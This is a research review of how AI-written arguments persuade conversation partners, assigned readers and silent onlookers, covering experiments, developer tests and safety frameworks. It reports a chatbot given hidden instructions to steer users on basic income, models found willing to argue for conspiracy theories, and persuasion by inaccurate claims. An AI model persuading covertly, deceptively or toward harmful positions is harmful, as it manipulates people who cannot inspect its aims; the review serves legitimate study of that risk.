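# Measuring how AI-written arguments persuade onlookers

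## Partners, readers and onlookers, and how persuasion is measured

Most research on AI persuasion concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can write a fluent argument for almost any position. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues), which surveys studies made public between January 2022 and October 2025, defines persuasion as a deliberate attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a chosen direction. Researchers often test for it by having a volunteer talk with a model and measuring how far the volunteer's opinion shifts. Public arguments also reach people who take no part in them, and researchers know far less about how the arguments affect those people.

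### Three roles

Suppose a resident posts on X (formerly Twitter) that their city should scrap its new bus lanes. An AI account replies with figures on journey times. The resident objects that the figures leave out deliveries to shops, and the account answers that too. Nine hundred other people see the thread. Some read all of it and others only two lines, but none of them write anything.

The resident is the conversation partner, who exchanges messages with the persuader. The nine hundred are onlookers, people who see a public argument written in answer to someone else and do not reply.

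Exchanges of this kind already happen on X, where users can summon Grok, xAI's chatbot, by tagging its name. Anyone who opens the thread can read the answer. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 such requests and their replies from March to May 2025, and found that about 80% of the requests were made inside an existing thread. In *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of requests to verify posts, the median delay before Grok answered was 59 seconds. *Asking Grok* also found that the replies rarely reached people other than the user who had asked, so a thread with nine hundred silent readers is unusually busy.

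In such threads, the person being corrected often fits neither role neatly. When a stranger tags Grok under the resident's post, Grok replies to the stranger but corrects the resident, who may never respond. Counting the resident as an onlooker would group someone who has a stake in being right with people who have none.

Some people who argue online already write for onlookers. In *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people respond to false news, several interviewees said they challenged dubious posts for the sake of silent readers. One considered their opponents the most extreme in their thinking and had no hope of convincing them, but argued with them for the benefit of anyone else who might be reading. An operator could give an AI account the same aim, and a test that questioned only the partner would then miss the intended audience.

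Many experiments use assigned readers instead of partners or onlookers. Assigned readers are participants who are told to read a persuasive message and cannot reply to it. In one experiment in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 7,996 people each read five set paragraphs, four about political propositions and one on an unrelated subject, and rated their views before and after. Like onlookers, assigned readers read without replying. But they have agreed to read the message, and it is not part of a dispute with someone else. Results from assigned readers may therefore be a poor proxy for results from onlookers.

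### How many people only read

According to the 90-9-1 rule, a common rule of thumb, 90% of the people in an online community only read, 9% contribute occasionally, and 1% write most of the material. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), a study of news comments, uses the rule to estimate how many readers its data leave out. The rule is more a rough generalization than a measurement, but recent numbers from Reddit, a large network of discussion forums, are close to it.

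In its transparency report for July to December 2025, Reddit counted 2.2 billion posts and comments, or about 12 million a day. Reddit also reported 121.4 million daily visitors for the last quarter of that year. Even if every post and comment had come from a different person, the share of a day's visitors who wrote anything would have been

12 million ÷ 121.4 million ≈ 0.10

On a given day, roughly 90% or more of Reddit's visitors only read. This is the best current figure for a large public forum. The true share is probably higher, since prolific users write many comments a day and automated accounts write some too. The figure's main limit is that it covers a single day. Someone who only reads on Tuesday may comment on Wednesday, so it does not mean that 90% of Reddit's users never write.

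Over longer periods, more people comment. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, admitted 520 Reddit users to private political discussion groups for four weeks in 2024. Of these, 331 commented at least once and 189 (36%) stayed silent. The silent share was lowered because two of the six groups paid members to comment, and raised because some members ignored the study altogether after joining. The silent share was lower still in *Understanding adults’ experiences of using online communities* (2026), by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. In a November 2025 survey of 2,219 people who had used an online community in the past year, 86% said they had at some time commented in the one they used most.

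Counts of registered members give different estimates of how many people stay silent. According to *Understanding the Engagement and Interaction of Superusers and Regular Users*, 60 to 70% of the members of two British forums on respiratory health had never posted. Discourse, which makes forum software, says in its undated *Community Guide* that about six in seven members of its own forum are silent. It adds that more than half of the traffic comes from people who have not logged in, so a count of members misses them. Earlier studies cited in a 2016 asthma trial, *A Web-Based and Mobile Health Social Support Intervention to Promote Adherence*, put the silent share anywhere from 0 to 99%.

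A reader is an onlooker in any thread where they don't comment. Someone who comments once a day may have read dozens of other threads that day without commenting, so the silent share of one thread's readers should usually be higher than Reddit's daily figure. The silent share may also be growing. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports that 49% of adult social media users in Britain actively posted, shared or commented in autumn 2025, down from 61% in 2024, though Ofcom changed its survey method in between and treats the trend as indicative only.

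Silent readers also differ from members who post. Oswald and colleagues found that members who saw the discussions as toxic or disrespectful were more likely to write nothing. Experiments that recruit people willing to debate a chatbot may therefore attract different kinds of people from those who only read.

### What changes for an onlooker

An onlooker's position differs from a partner's in four ways, and each could alter how far an argument moves them.

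The resident in the bus-lane thread could raise an objection and get an answer. An onlooker who worried about the cost of the lanes had no chance to do so, and was still worried after reading. The AI account also built its replies around what the resident had written, so the onlooker read arguments fitted to another person's doubts. Attention differs too, because a partner generally has to read a message to answer it, while an onlooker may read only a sentence or two before moving on.

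The fourth difference is that onlookers see other people's reactions, including likes, jeers, rival replies, and whether the resident conceded anything. Participants in Ofcom's study said that likes and trending markers helped them see what was popular. Partners see some of these reactions in a public thread but none in a private laboratory chat.

Only experiments can show whether onlookers are harder or easier to persuade than the people in the conversation. Onlookers might be easier to persuade because nobody is contradicting them and they have no position to defend in front of an audience.

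### From ratings to effects

To learn how far an argument moves opinion, researchers need a numerical measure of opinion and a fair comparison. They usually measure opinion with a rating scale, on which participants mark their agreement with a statement, such as "The city should keep its bus lanes", from 0 (none) to 100 (complete). Researchers often average the answers to several similar statements, so that one oddly worded statement has less effect on the result.

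The comparison comes from random assignment. A computer places each participant by chance in a treatment group, which gets the persuasive message, or a control group, which gets something unrelated. Chance makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else. If they then differ by more than chance would readily produce, the message is the likely cause. Take an invented experiment with 400 people, half of whom read the AI account's case for the bus lanes:

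| Group | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|
| Read the case for bus lanes | 50 | 57 |
| Read a text on gardening | 50 | 51 |

The first group rose by 7 points. The control group rose by 1 without reading any argument, perhaps because answering the same question twice made some people think again. The treatment effect is the gap between the groups afterwards:

treatment effect = 57 − 51 = 6 points

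A six-point shift is an average, so everyone may have moved by 6 points, or one person in ten may have moved by 60 and the rest not at all. It also doesn't mean that 6% of people changed sides. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, compares a shift of about 10 points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring wine.

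Studies with different scales need a common unit, and the standard deviation supplies one. It describes how widely people's answers spread around their average. If the ratings in the bus-lane experiment have a standard deviation of 25 points, then

standardised effect = 6 ÷ 25 = 0.24

The same result can look very different in different units. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), some participants had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone. The conversation moved attitudes by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, a standardised effect of 0.36, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. When the researchers treated one survey item as a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the same conversation shifted the result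 by 21 percentage points. Standardised effects also depend on how much people disagree beforehand. On an issue where the standard deviation was only 12 points, the same 6-point change described above would be a standardised effect of 0.5.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, applied the basic method to conversation partners and found AI more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. In their experiments on attitudes, participants rated one of ten British policy positions on three items scored from 0 to 100, then rated it again after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject, so the comparison separates the effect of the attempt to persuade from the effect of chatting.

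The same subtraction works for onlookers. Treated participants would see the bus-lane thread with the AI account's replies, and control participants would see it without them.

Studies that ask people to rate their opinions can overstate how much an argument persuades them. Participants who guess the purpose of a study may report the change of mind they think the researchers want. Paying people to read a whole argument that they would have ignored at home can also inflate the effect. And people who rate their opinions minutes after reading may report a shift that later fades.

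Persuasive effects can fade severely. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The 95% confidence interval for the later effect, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.4 to 3.3. The remaining effect is some evidence against the worry that participants guessed the study's purpose and told the researchers what they wanted to hear, since people would be unlikely to keep that up for months.

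Velez and colleagues compared their single assigned conversation with eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use, in which the chatbot added arguments about basic income whenever the subject could arise naturally. The eight weeks produced a standardised effect of 0.034, about a tenth of the single conversation's effect, and 40% of the participants assigned to that chatbot never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income. Requiring participants to pay attention is an especially serious problem in studies of onlookers, who normally scroll past.

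A treatment effect also doesn't measure whether the means of persuasion were fair. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasive impact as accurate ones, so the ratings might have risen by the same 6 points if the AI account had invented its journey times.

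## What current AI persuasion evaluations measure

Current evaluations of AI persuasion mostly measure how well a model persuades people who talk with it or are assigned to read its arguments. A few measure only whether a model tries to persuade. Evidence about onlookers therefore has to be inferred from tests on people in other roles.

### Live conversation

The most demanding test of AI against human persuaders is a set of four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2026, with support from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In 18,978 conversations, humans or AI models tried to persuade 6,923 participants. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking with a person or a machine.

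Three of the experiments matched the AI against several kinds of human persuader on British policy. The least skilled were 132 ordinary online workers. The researchers found talented amateurs by holding a four-round tournament among 1,154 people and inviting roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research.

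In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after spending eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The third experiment used 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them (points) |
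|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Coaching raised the debaters' effect by 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from chance. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with a human.

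Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The researchers therefore tested an AI held to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and participants felt they had learned less from it. Across 13 sets of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The restriction changed both length and speed, so their effects can't be separated, but the pattern in the claims suggests that length matters more.

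Reply speed makes no difference to onlookers who arrive after the exchange is over. Length could help or hurt persuasion. Onlookers who read the whole exchange see every claim the partner saw, but those who read only two lines of a 294-word reply see one or two claims at most, so an advantage that depends on making many claims may shrink when people skim.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers, or, in the control group, with an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. When the researchers offered participants a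 new £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

Opinions and actions may respond to different kinds of argument. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared eight persuasion strategies and found little correlation between their effects on attitudes and on behaviour (r = 0.18, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one). Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to get them to sign a petition. Eight strategies are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but evaluators who measure only agreement could misjudge which strategy is most dangerous, whether they are studying onlookers or the AI's conversation partners.

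### When nobody has to have the conversation

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to hold a persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues let people choose their own topics in the eight-week experiment described earlier. Stealth persuasion in that experiment had about a tenth of the effect of one overt conversation (0.034 versus 0.36 standard deviations).

The researchers recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks before the test began. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups. One group kept the ordinary chatbot. Another got the stealth version, which had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of basic income. The last used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had the overt conversation. Participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week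 but chose the topics themselves.

The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. After five weeks, basic income had come up in conversations with only a third of the stealth group. The researchers then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, which helped raise the share to 60%. Even so, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

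This scarcity explains only part of the tenfold gap. Assignment to the stealth chatbot raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If those people had moved as far as people did after the overt conversation, the average effect across the whole group would have been

0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18

The observed effect was about a fifth of that. Dividing it by the share reached gives the effect on the people who actually heard an argument:

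0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

Failing to reach half the group roughly halved the effect, and weaker persuasion among those reached reduced it by a further factor of about five.

The stealth arguments were probably weaker because they were brief asides. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. The effect may also have faded, since some people had heard the argument weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.14 on those who heard an argument, still only about two-fifths of the overt effect. However, these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

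The experiment shows how much a forced-exposure test can overstate persuasion in ordinary use, but 0.034 isn't an estimate for onlookers. Onlookers resemble the stealth group mainly in that they can miss the message. The stealth chatbot had to work its argument into conversations about other topics, whereas the AI account in the bus-lane thread argues openly and at length, so anyone who stops to read gets the full argument.

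The same arithmetic applies to them:

average effect on the audience = share who read × effect on those who read

Suppose a fifth of the nine hundred people who see the thread read enough of it to be moved by 0.2 standard deviations, and the rest scroll past unaffected. The average effect on the audience would be 0.04 standard deviations. An experiment that made everyone read the thread would find an effect of 0.2, because no one in it could scroll past.

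### One-way messages

Experiments that assign people a text to read put them closer to an onlooker's position. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments, run at Stanford in late 2022 with 4,829 Americans. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading either a persuasive message or a neutral text on a topic such as the history of skiing.

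AI-written messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points, and messages by ordinary people raised it by 3.4. For a ban on assault weapons, a much more divisive policy in the United States, AI messages raised support by 1.8 points and human messages by 2.4. Neither difference between AI and human authors was statistically significant. In the third experiment, AI messages on four other policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave, raised support by an average of 3.2 points. About 94% of people who read an AI message in the weapons study thought a human had written it.

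The AI messages had a larger effect on people who already supported the policy. The audience for a public argument usually includes supporters, opponents and people with no view, so the average shift may depend heavily on how many of each are reading. A test that recruits only opponents, because they have the most room to change their minds, could miss the effect of an argument that mainly strengthens supporters' views.

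Bai and colleagues used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old, so their results don't show how persuasive a current model's messages would be. The same problem affects the broadest summary of comparisons between AI and human persuaders, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025). It combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference (0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09).

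The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model in the data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the later results comparing AI with debaters and canvassers are better evidence about recent models in conversation. The studies varied far more than chance would explain, so an average near zero may hide settings where AI did well and others where it did badly.

Much of this variation comes from combining very different tasks. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven studies, measured whether quiz takers went along with their persuader. Others asked readers to rate how effective they found a message. Hölbling and colleagues warn that such ratings may overestimate real persuasion.

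### How much conversation adds

If the same model argues the same case in a conversation and in a single written message, the difference between the two effects shows how much conversation adds. The best estimates come from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in *Science*. The paper's three experiments involved 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Most treated participants talked with a model, for about nine minutes on average, while others read a single 200-word persuasive message.

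With GPT-4o, conversation moved people 2.94 points more than the static message, an increase of 41%. With GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. These figures imply that the static messages were themselves fairly persuasive:

GPT-4o: 2.94 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 7.2 points

GPT-4.5: 3.60 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 6.9 points

Reading a short message therefore produced about two-thirds to 70% of the effect of a conversation.

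*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for conversation over single messages. In two experiments with 3,681 Americans in total, GPT-4 tried to change people's views on immigration or on teachers expressing political opinions in class. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one tailored to them. Others had six-turn conversations in which the model either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a method that draws out people's own reasons for change. All four approaches moved people by about 2.5 to 4 points.

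The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues designed their experiments to detect differences of 2 points or more. If a static message moves people by 3 points, a 41 to 52% advantage for conversation comes to 1.2 to 1.6 points, which experiments of that size could easily miss. The larger British experiments are better evidence that conversation persuades more than a static message, but the percentage advantage they found may not hold for other countries, issues or models.

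The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues also separates conversations from single messages, but it can't settle the matter. It compares AI's lead over humans in each format, and that lead would stay the same if conversation made both equally more persuasive. The lead did not differ significantly between formats when the researchers considered format alone. A large difference appeared when they also adjusted for the model and the subject, but that analysis fitted six quantities to twelve data points, and they caution that it may be overfitted.

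The static message's effect, two-thirds of the effect on a conversation partner, is not a reliable estimate of the effect on an onlooker. The static message was a complete case written for its reader, while the AI account's replies in the bus-lane thread answer only the resident's objections. If the resident asks only about deliveries, the account may never mention the point that would have persuaded someone else.

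An onlooker may also receive much more information than the assigned readers did, because a full thread can contain several times the text of a 200-word message. In the 2025 experiments, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Someone who read the whole thread might therefore be persuaded more than the static-message readers were, though someone who read only one line would probably be persuaded less.

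Arguments tailored to someone else may be only slightly less persuasive to an onlooker. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that giving the model information about its partner, such as age, politics and reasons for holding a view, increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average. But models without that information could still respond to what the partner wrote, so the result doesn't show how much less persuasive replies are to an onlooker when they answer someone else's objections.

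The static-message experiments also left out other people's reactions, so the ratio isn't reliable for a public thread. As a rough check, though, it shows that reading alone can persuade people.

### Arguing back

How much partners argue back may depend on whether they think the other side is a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking with another participant and others with a chatbot, but a language model wrote every reply and always argued against the participant's starting position.

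People who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Pilot studies suggested this was because participants saw an AI's position as fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. The topics were mild, and people may argue back harder about immigration or gun control, whether they think their partner is an AI or a person.

This could affect onlookers in two ways. If the resident gives up because the account is an AI, onlookers will see fewer objections in the thread. They might also make fewer silent objections of their own when reading an AI's argument than a person's, but experiments on partners can't show whether they do.

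Studies of assigned readers offer some evidence that an AI label on a public account may do little to protect the people reading it. Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes four experiments by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, in which people read arguments against their own views. Everyone read the same text, but some believed a person had written it and others believed an AI had. Readers were more open to the opposing view when they thought it came from an AI, which they saw as better informed and less intent on persuading them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found that labels did not make AI messages less persuasive either.

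### Developers' own tests

AI companies have used several of these methods to test their own models. OpenAI tested models it released in 2024 and early 2025 on posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The models wrote replies to the posts, and human evaluators read each post with either an AI reply or a human one and rated how persuasive the reply was. An AI reply scored higher than a randomly chosen human reply about 80 to 90% of the time. OpenAI did not post the AI replies on the forum, unlike the University of Zurich researchers who posted AI-written arguments there.

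The evaluators in this test were close to being onlookers, because they read an argument addressed to someone else. But OpenAI asked them to judge the reply and did not measure whether their own opinions changed. Bai and colleagues point out that making people think better of a message doesn't necessarily change their attitudes. Unlike real onlookers, the evaluators also had to read every reply. Asking them for their own views before and after reading, with a control group, would have brought the test much closer to measuring how onlookers are persuaded.

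An earlier test by Anthropic, in 2024, did measure changes of opinion. Participants rated how strongly they agreed with a claim, read a short argument for it written by a person or a Claude model, and rated their agreement again. Newer models were more persuasive than older ones, and Claude 3 Opus, the strongest at the time, was statistically indistinguishable from the human writers in persuasiveness. The participants were assigned the arguments to read rather than coming across them as onlookers, and the models are now out of date.

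Other tests measure whether a model will try to persuade. Outside researchers built the Attempt to Persuade evaluation in 2025 to see whether models would argue for harmful positions, including conspiracy theories. One language model played the persuader, another played the person to be persuaded, and an automated judge decided whether the first had tried to persuade the second. Many leading models tried to persuade the other model of harmful positions. The method can find gaps in a model's safeguards without exposing people to harmful arguments, but it can't measure whether those arguments would persuade them.

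Google DeepMind (2026) set out to measure both the effectiveness of AI manipulation and a model's willingness to attempt it. Researchers first recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a comparison group without AI or to one of two AI groups, which DeepMind calls explicit and non-explicit steering. Afterwards they measured attitudes again, tested behaviour and told participants the purpose of the study. This design covers more of what matters than a persuasion score alone, since how well a model manipulates people may not match how often it does so. The study had no separate group of people watching the exchange.

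### Safety frameworks and the EU code

Companies' safety frameworks set out which dangerous capabilities the companies will test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI and Google have moved in opposite directions on persuasion.

OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four tracked risk categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three tracked categories, which don't include persuasion. OpenAI said it would handle the risk in other ways, including its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

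Fortune (2025) quoted one critic who thought the decision was a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. A safety researcher who spoke anonymously considered it reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before a model's release. Laboratory tests indeed can't reproduce the public setting in which people will encounter the arguments, but the experiments above show that companies can at least measure effects on partners and assigned readers before release.

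Regulation has since brought manipulation back into OpenAI's formal commitments. In May 2026, the company released its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and EU requirements. The framework covers harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so OpenAI now has to assess manipulation under it. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but that framework still does not track persuasion.

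Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A critical capability level is a threshold at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps manipulation as one of three kinds of misuse risk and requires an assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. The April 2026 update introduced lower warning levels for some other risks, but not for manipulation.

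Google defines the danger in terms of large-scale harm. Public arguments are one way to cause such harm, because a single reply can reach many people. A model could stay below a threshold based on private conversations and still have a large total effect on audiences, or exceed it and have little effect on people who scroll past.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code's Safety and Security chapter treats harmful manipulation as one of four main systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to the public or society. The other three are the same ones OpenAI's governance framework lists. According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. A smaller developer could therefore fall outside it, even if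 its model runs thousands of persuasive accounts.

### Who was measured

| Evaluation | Person measured | Outcome | Any onlooker measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Conversation partner | Agreement with a policy; donations | No |
| Velez and colleagues | Chatbot user, in ordinary use or one overt conversation | Support for basic income | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Conversation partner; assigned reader | Agreement with a policy | No |
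| Argyle and colleagues | Conversation partner; assigned reader | Policy attitudes | No |
| Bai and colleagues | Assigned reader | Support for a policy | No |
| Tomaino | Conversation partner | Change of opinion; arguing back | No |
| OpenAI's ChangeMyView comparison | Evaluator reading a reply to someone else | Rating of the reply's persuasiveness | No change of opinion measured |
| Anthropic's 2024 test | Assigned reader | Agreement with a claim | No |
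| Attempt to Persuade | Nobody; a model plays the user | Whether the model tries to persuade | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Study participant | Attitudes and behaviour | No |

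## Experiments on people who overhear or watch humans argue

None of the AI evaluations above measured whether an onlooker's opinion changed. Psychologists have studied this with human speakers since the early 1960s, first with overheard conversations and later with broadcast debates and invented social media feeds. The participants could not reply, and in most of the experiments the argument was part of an exchange between other people, so they were more like onlookers than most of the assigned readers in AI studies are.

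### Conversations that seem private

In 1962 Elaine Walster and Leon Festinger tested whether people are easier to persuade when they think a speaker doesn't know they are listening. Students at Stanford University toured a psychology laboratory and were led to believe that graduate students often sat and talked there. Their guide invited them to try "blind listening", supposedly a common technique for studying groups. Half of the tour groups believed that the graduate students knew about the visitors, and half believed that the graduate students didn't.

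In fact, every visitor heard the same six-minute recording. The speakers dismissed the link between smoking and lung cancer as a misconception, cited studies that did not exist, and suggested that smoking might do some good by relieving tension. A week later, a different experimenter came to a regular class with a medical survey, supposedly from the US National Institutes of Health, that included four questions about smoking and cancer. The recording had persuaded students significantly more if they thought the speakers were unaware of them.

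Both groups heard the same words, so what they believed about the speakers probably explains the difference. The week's delay and the disguised survey make it unlikely that students gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But nobody in either group talked with the speakers, so the experiment can't show whether onlookers are easier to persuade than conversation partners.

In a 1965 experiment, Timothy Brock and Lee Becker found that overhearing a message made it more persuasive only when the listeners cared about the issue and already found the position acceptable. Walster and Festinger's result may fit this pattern, since students who smoked had good reason to welcome a message that smoking was harmless. If so, overheard arguments mainly strengthen views that people are already inclined to hold. The AI-written messages that Bai and colleagues tested also had a larger effect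 on people who already supported the policy.

The usual explanation for the overhearing effect is that listeners don't suspect the speaker of trying to persuade them, because a speaker who doesn't know they are there can't be distorting the truth to influence them.

This explanation mostly doesn't apply to a public post. Anyone who writes on X knows that strangers can read their posts, so the onlookers in the bus-lane thread are more like the students who thought the speakers knew about them. Some of the effect might remain, because the AI account addresses the resident, and onlookers may think it is trying to persuade only the resident. They may also be less suspicious of an AI, as readers were in the experiments by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek.

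An operator could also stage the exchange by running both accounts and having one gradually persuade the other. Advertisers have long used a similar trick, in which one friend tells another about a product. To test whether suspicion matters in such cases, researchers could show all participants the same exchange and tell half of them it came from a private chat.

### Other people's reactions

Onlookers in a public thread can see how other readers responded. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, cites two experiments from the 1970s in which people heard an audience react to a message. They were less persuaded when the audience disapproved than when it approved. Chaiken suggested that people may use a consensus heuristic, rejecting a message because most others seem to reject it, without weighing its arguments.

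Chaiken's own experiments tested when people rely on such shortcuts. In one, 207 students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview with a university administrator, who argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should adopt a three-term year. The administrator gave two arguments or six, and either praised undergraduates or insulted them. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, and others a different one.

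Students who expected to discuss the topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the administrator's likability made no difference to them. Students who expected to discuss something else responded to the administrator's likability but not to the number of arguments.

The resident in the bus-lane thread is like a student preparing for a discussion, because the resident will have to answer the AI account's next reply. Most onlookers never expect to defend a view on bus lanes. If Chaiken's result carries over, extra arguments will affect the resident more than the onlookers, while likes, jeers and the account's manner will affect the onlookers more. AI's apparent advantage from making many factual claims could then shrink among onlookers, even if they read every word.

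In 1987, Axsom, Yates and Chaiken tested the effect of audience reactions by playing people a recorded speech with strong or weak arguments and an enthusiastic or unenthusiastic audience. The audience's response mainly influenced listeners who had little involvement in the issue, while highly involved listeners focused more on the quality of the arguments.

Opinions formed through such shortcuts may also fade sooner. Chaiken questioned students again by telephone about ten days after the interview experiment, and the results supported the prediction that opinions based on arguments would last longer than those based on the speaker. Onlookers persuaded by a large number of likes may therefore return to their earlier opinion sooner than those who followed the reasoning. An evaluation that shows participants only a transcript would leave out the likes, which an operator with many accounts could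 easily supply.

### Public debates with and without a reply

In *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (2019), Schmid and Betsch reported six online experiments on how replies that dispute a claim affect an audience. They analysed results from 1,773 people, who read a discussion from a radio programme or, in the first experiment, listened to it.

In five of the experiments, a guest on the programme argued against vaccination for dysomeria, a disease the researchers invented. The guest said that nobody should have to accept a vaccine that was less than 100% safe, and that the authorities were untrustworthy. In the other experiment, the guest argued against action on climate change. The researchers call this guest a science denier, meaning someone who rejects well-established findings whatever the evidence.

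Everyone met the same denier, but a computer assigned each participant at random to one of four versions of the discussion:

- **No reply:** the advocate for science was absent.
- **Topic rebuttal:** the advocate gave facts about the subject, such as the vaccine's safety record.
- **Technique rebuttal:** the advocate exposed the denier's rhetorical method, for example by explaining that no medical product can ever be 100% safe.
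- **Both:** the advocate gave the facts and exposed the method.

Participants rated their attitude to vaccination or climate action, and their intention to get vaccinated or take climate action, before and after the discussion. The table gives the combined results as Hedges' g, a standardised effect with a small correction for sample size. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Attitude | Intention |
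|---|---|---|
| After the discussion compared with before, all versions together | −0.32 (−0.46 to −0.17) | −0.21 (−0.35 to −0.08) |
| Advocate present compared with absent | 0.49 (0.37 to 0.60) | 0.57 (0.46 to 0.68) |
| Topic rebuttal compared with none | 0.21 (0.04 to 0.38) | 0.33 (0.24 to 0.43) |
| Technique rebuttal compared with none | 0.31 (0.22 to 0.41) | 0.31 (0.20 to 0.42) |
| Both rebuttals compared with one | 0.14 (−0.04 to 0.32) | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) |

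The −0.32 is a change over time, not a treatment effect, because the experiments had no control group that skipped the discussion. Some of the drop might have happened without the denier. American participants in the vaccination experiments started with an average attitude of about 86 out of 100, so they had far more room to fall than to rise.

The comparisons between versions are more reliable, because the experiments randomly assigned who saw a reply. They show that an advocate's answer can protect an audience that takes no part in the debate. The 0.49 measures how much less people's attitudes fell when the advocate answered, so it doesn't mean that the reply more than cancelled out the denier's effect. In five of the six experiments, the discussion usually did some damage even when the advocate answered.

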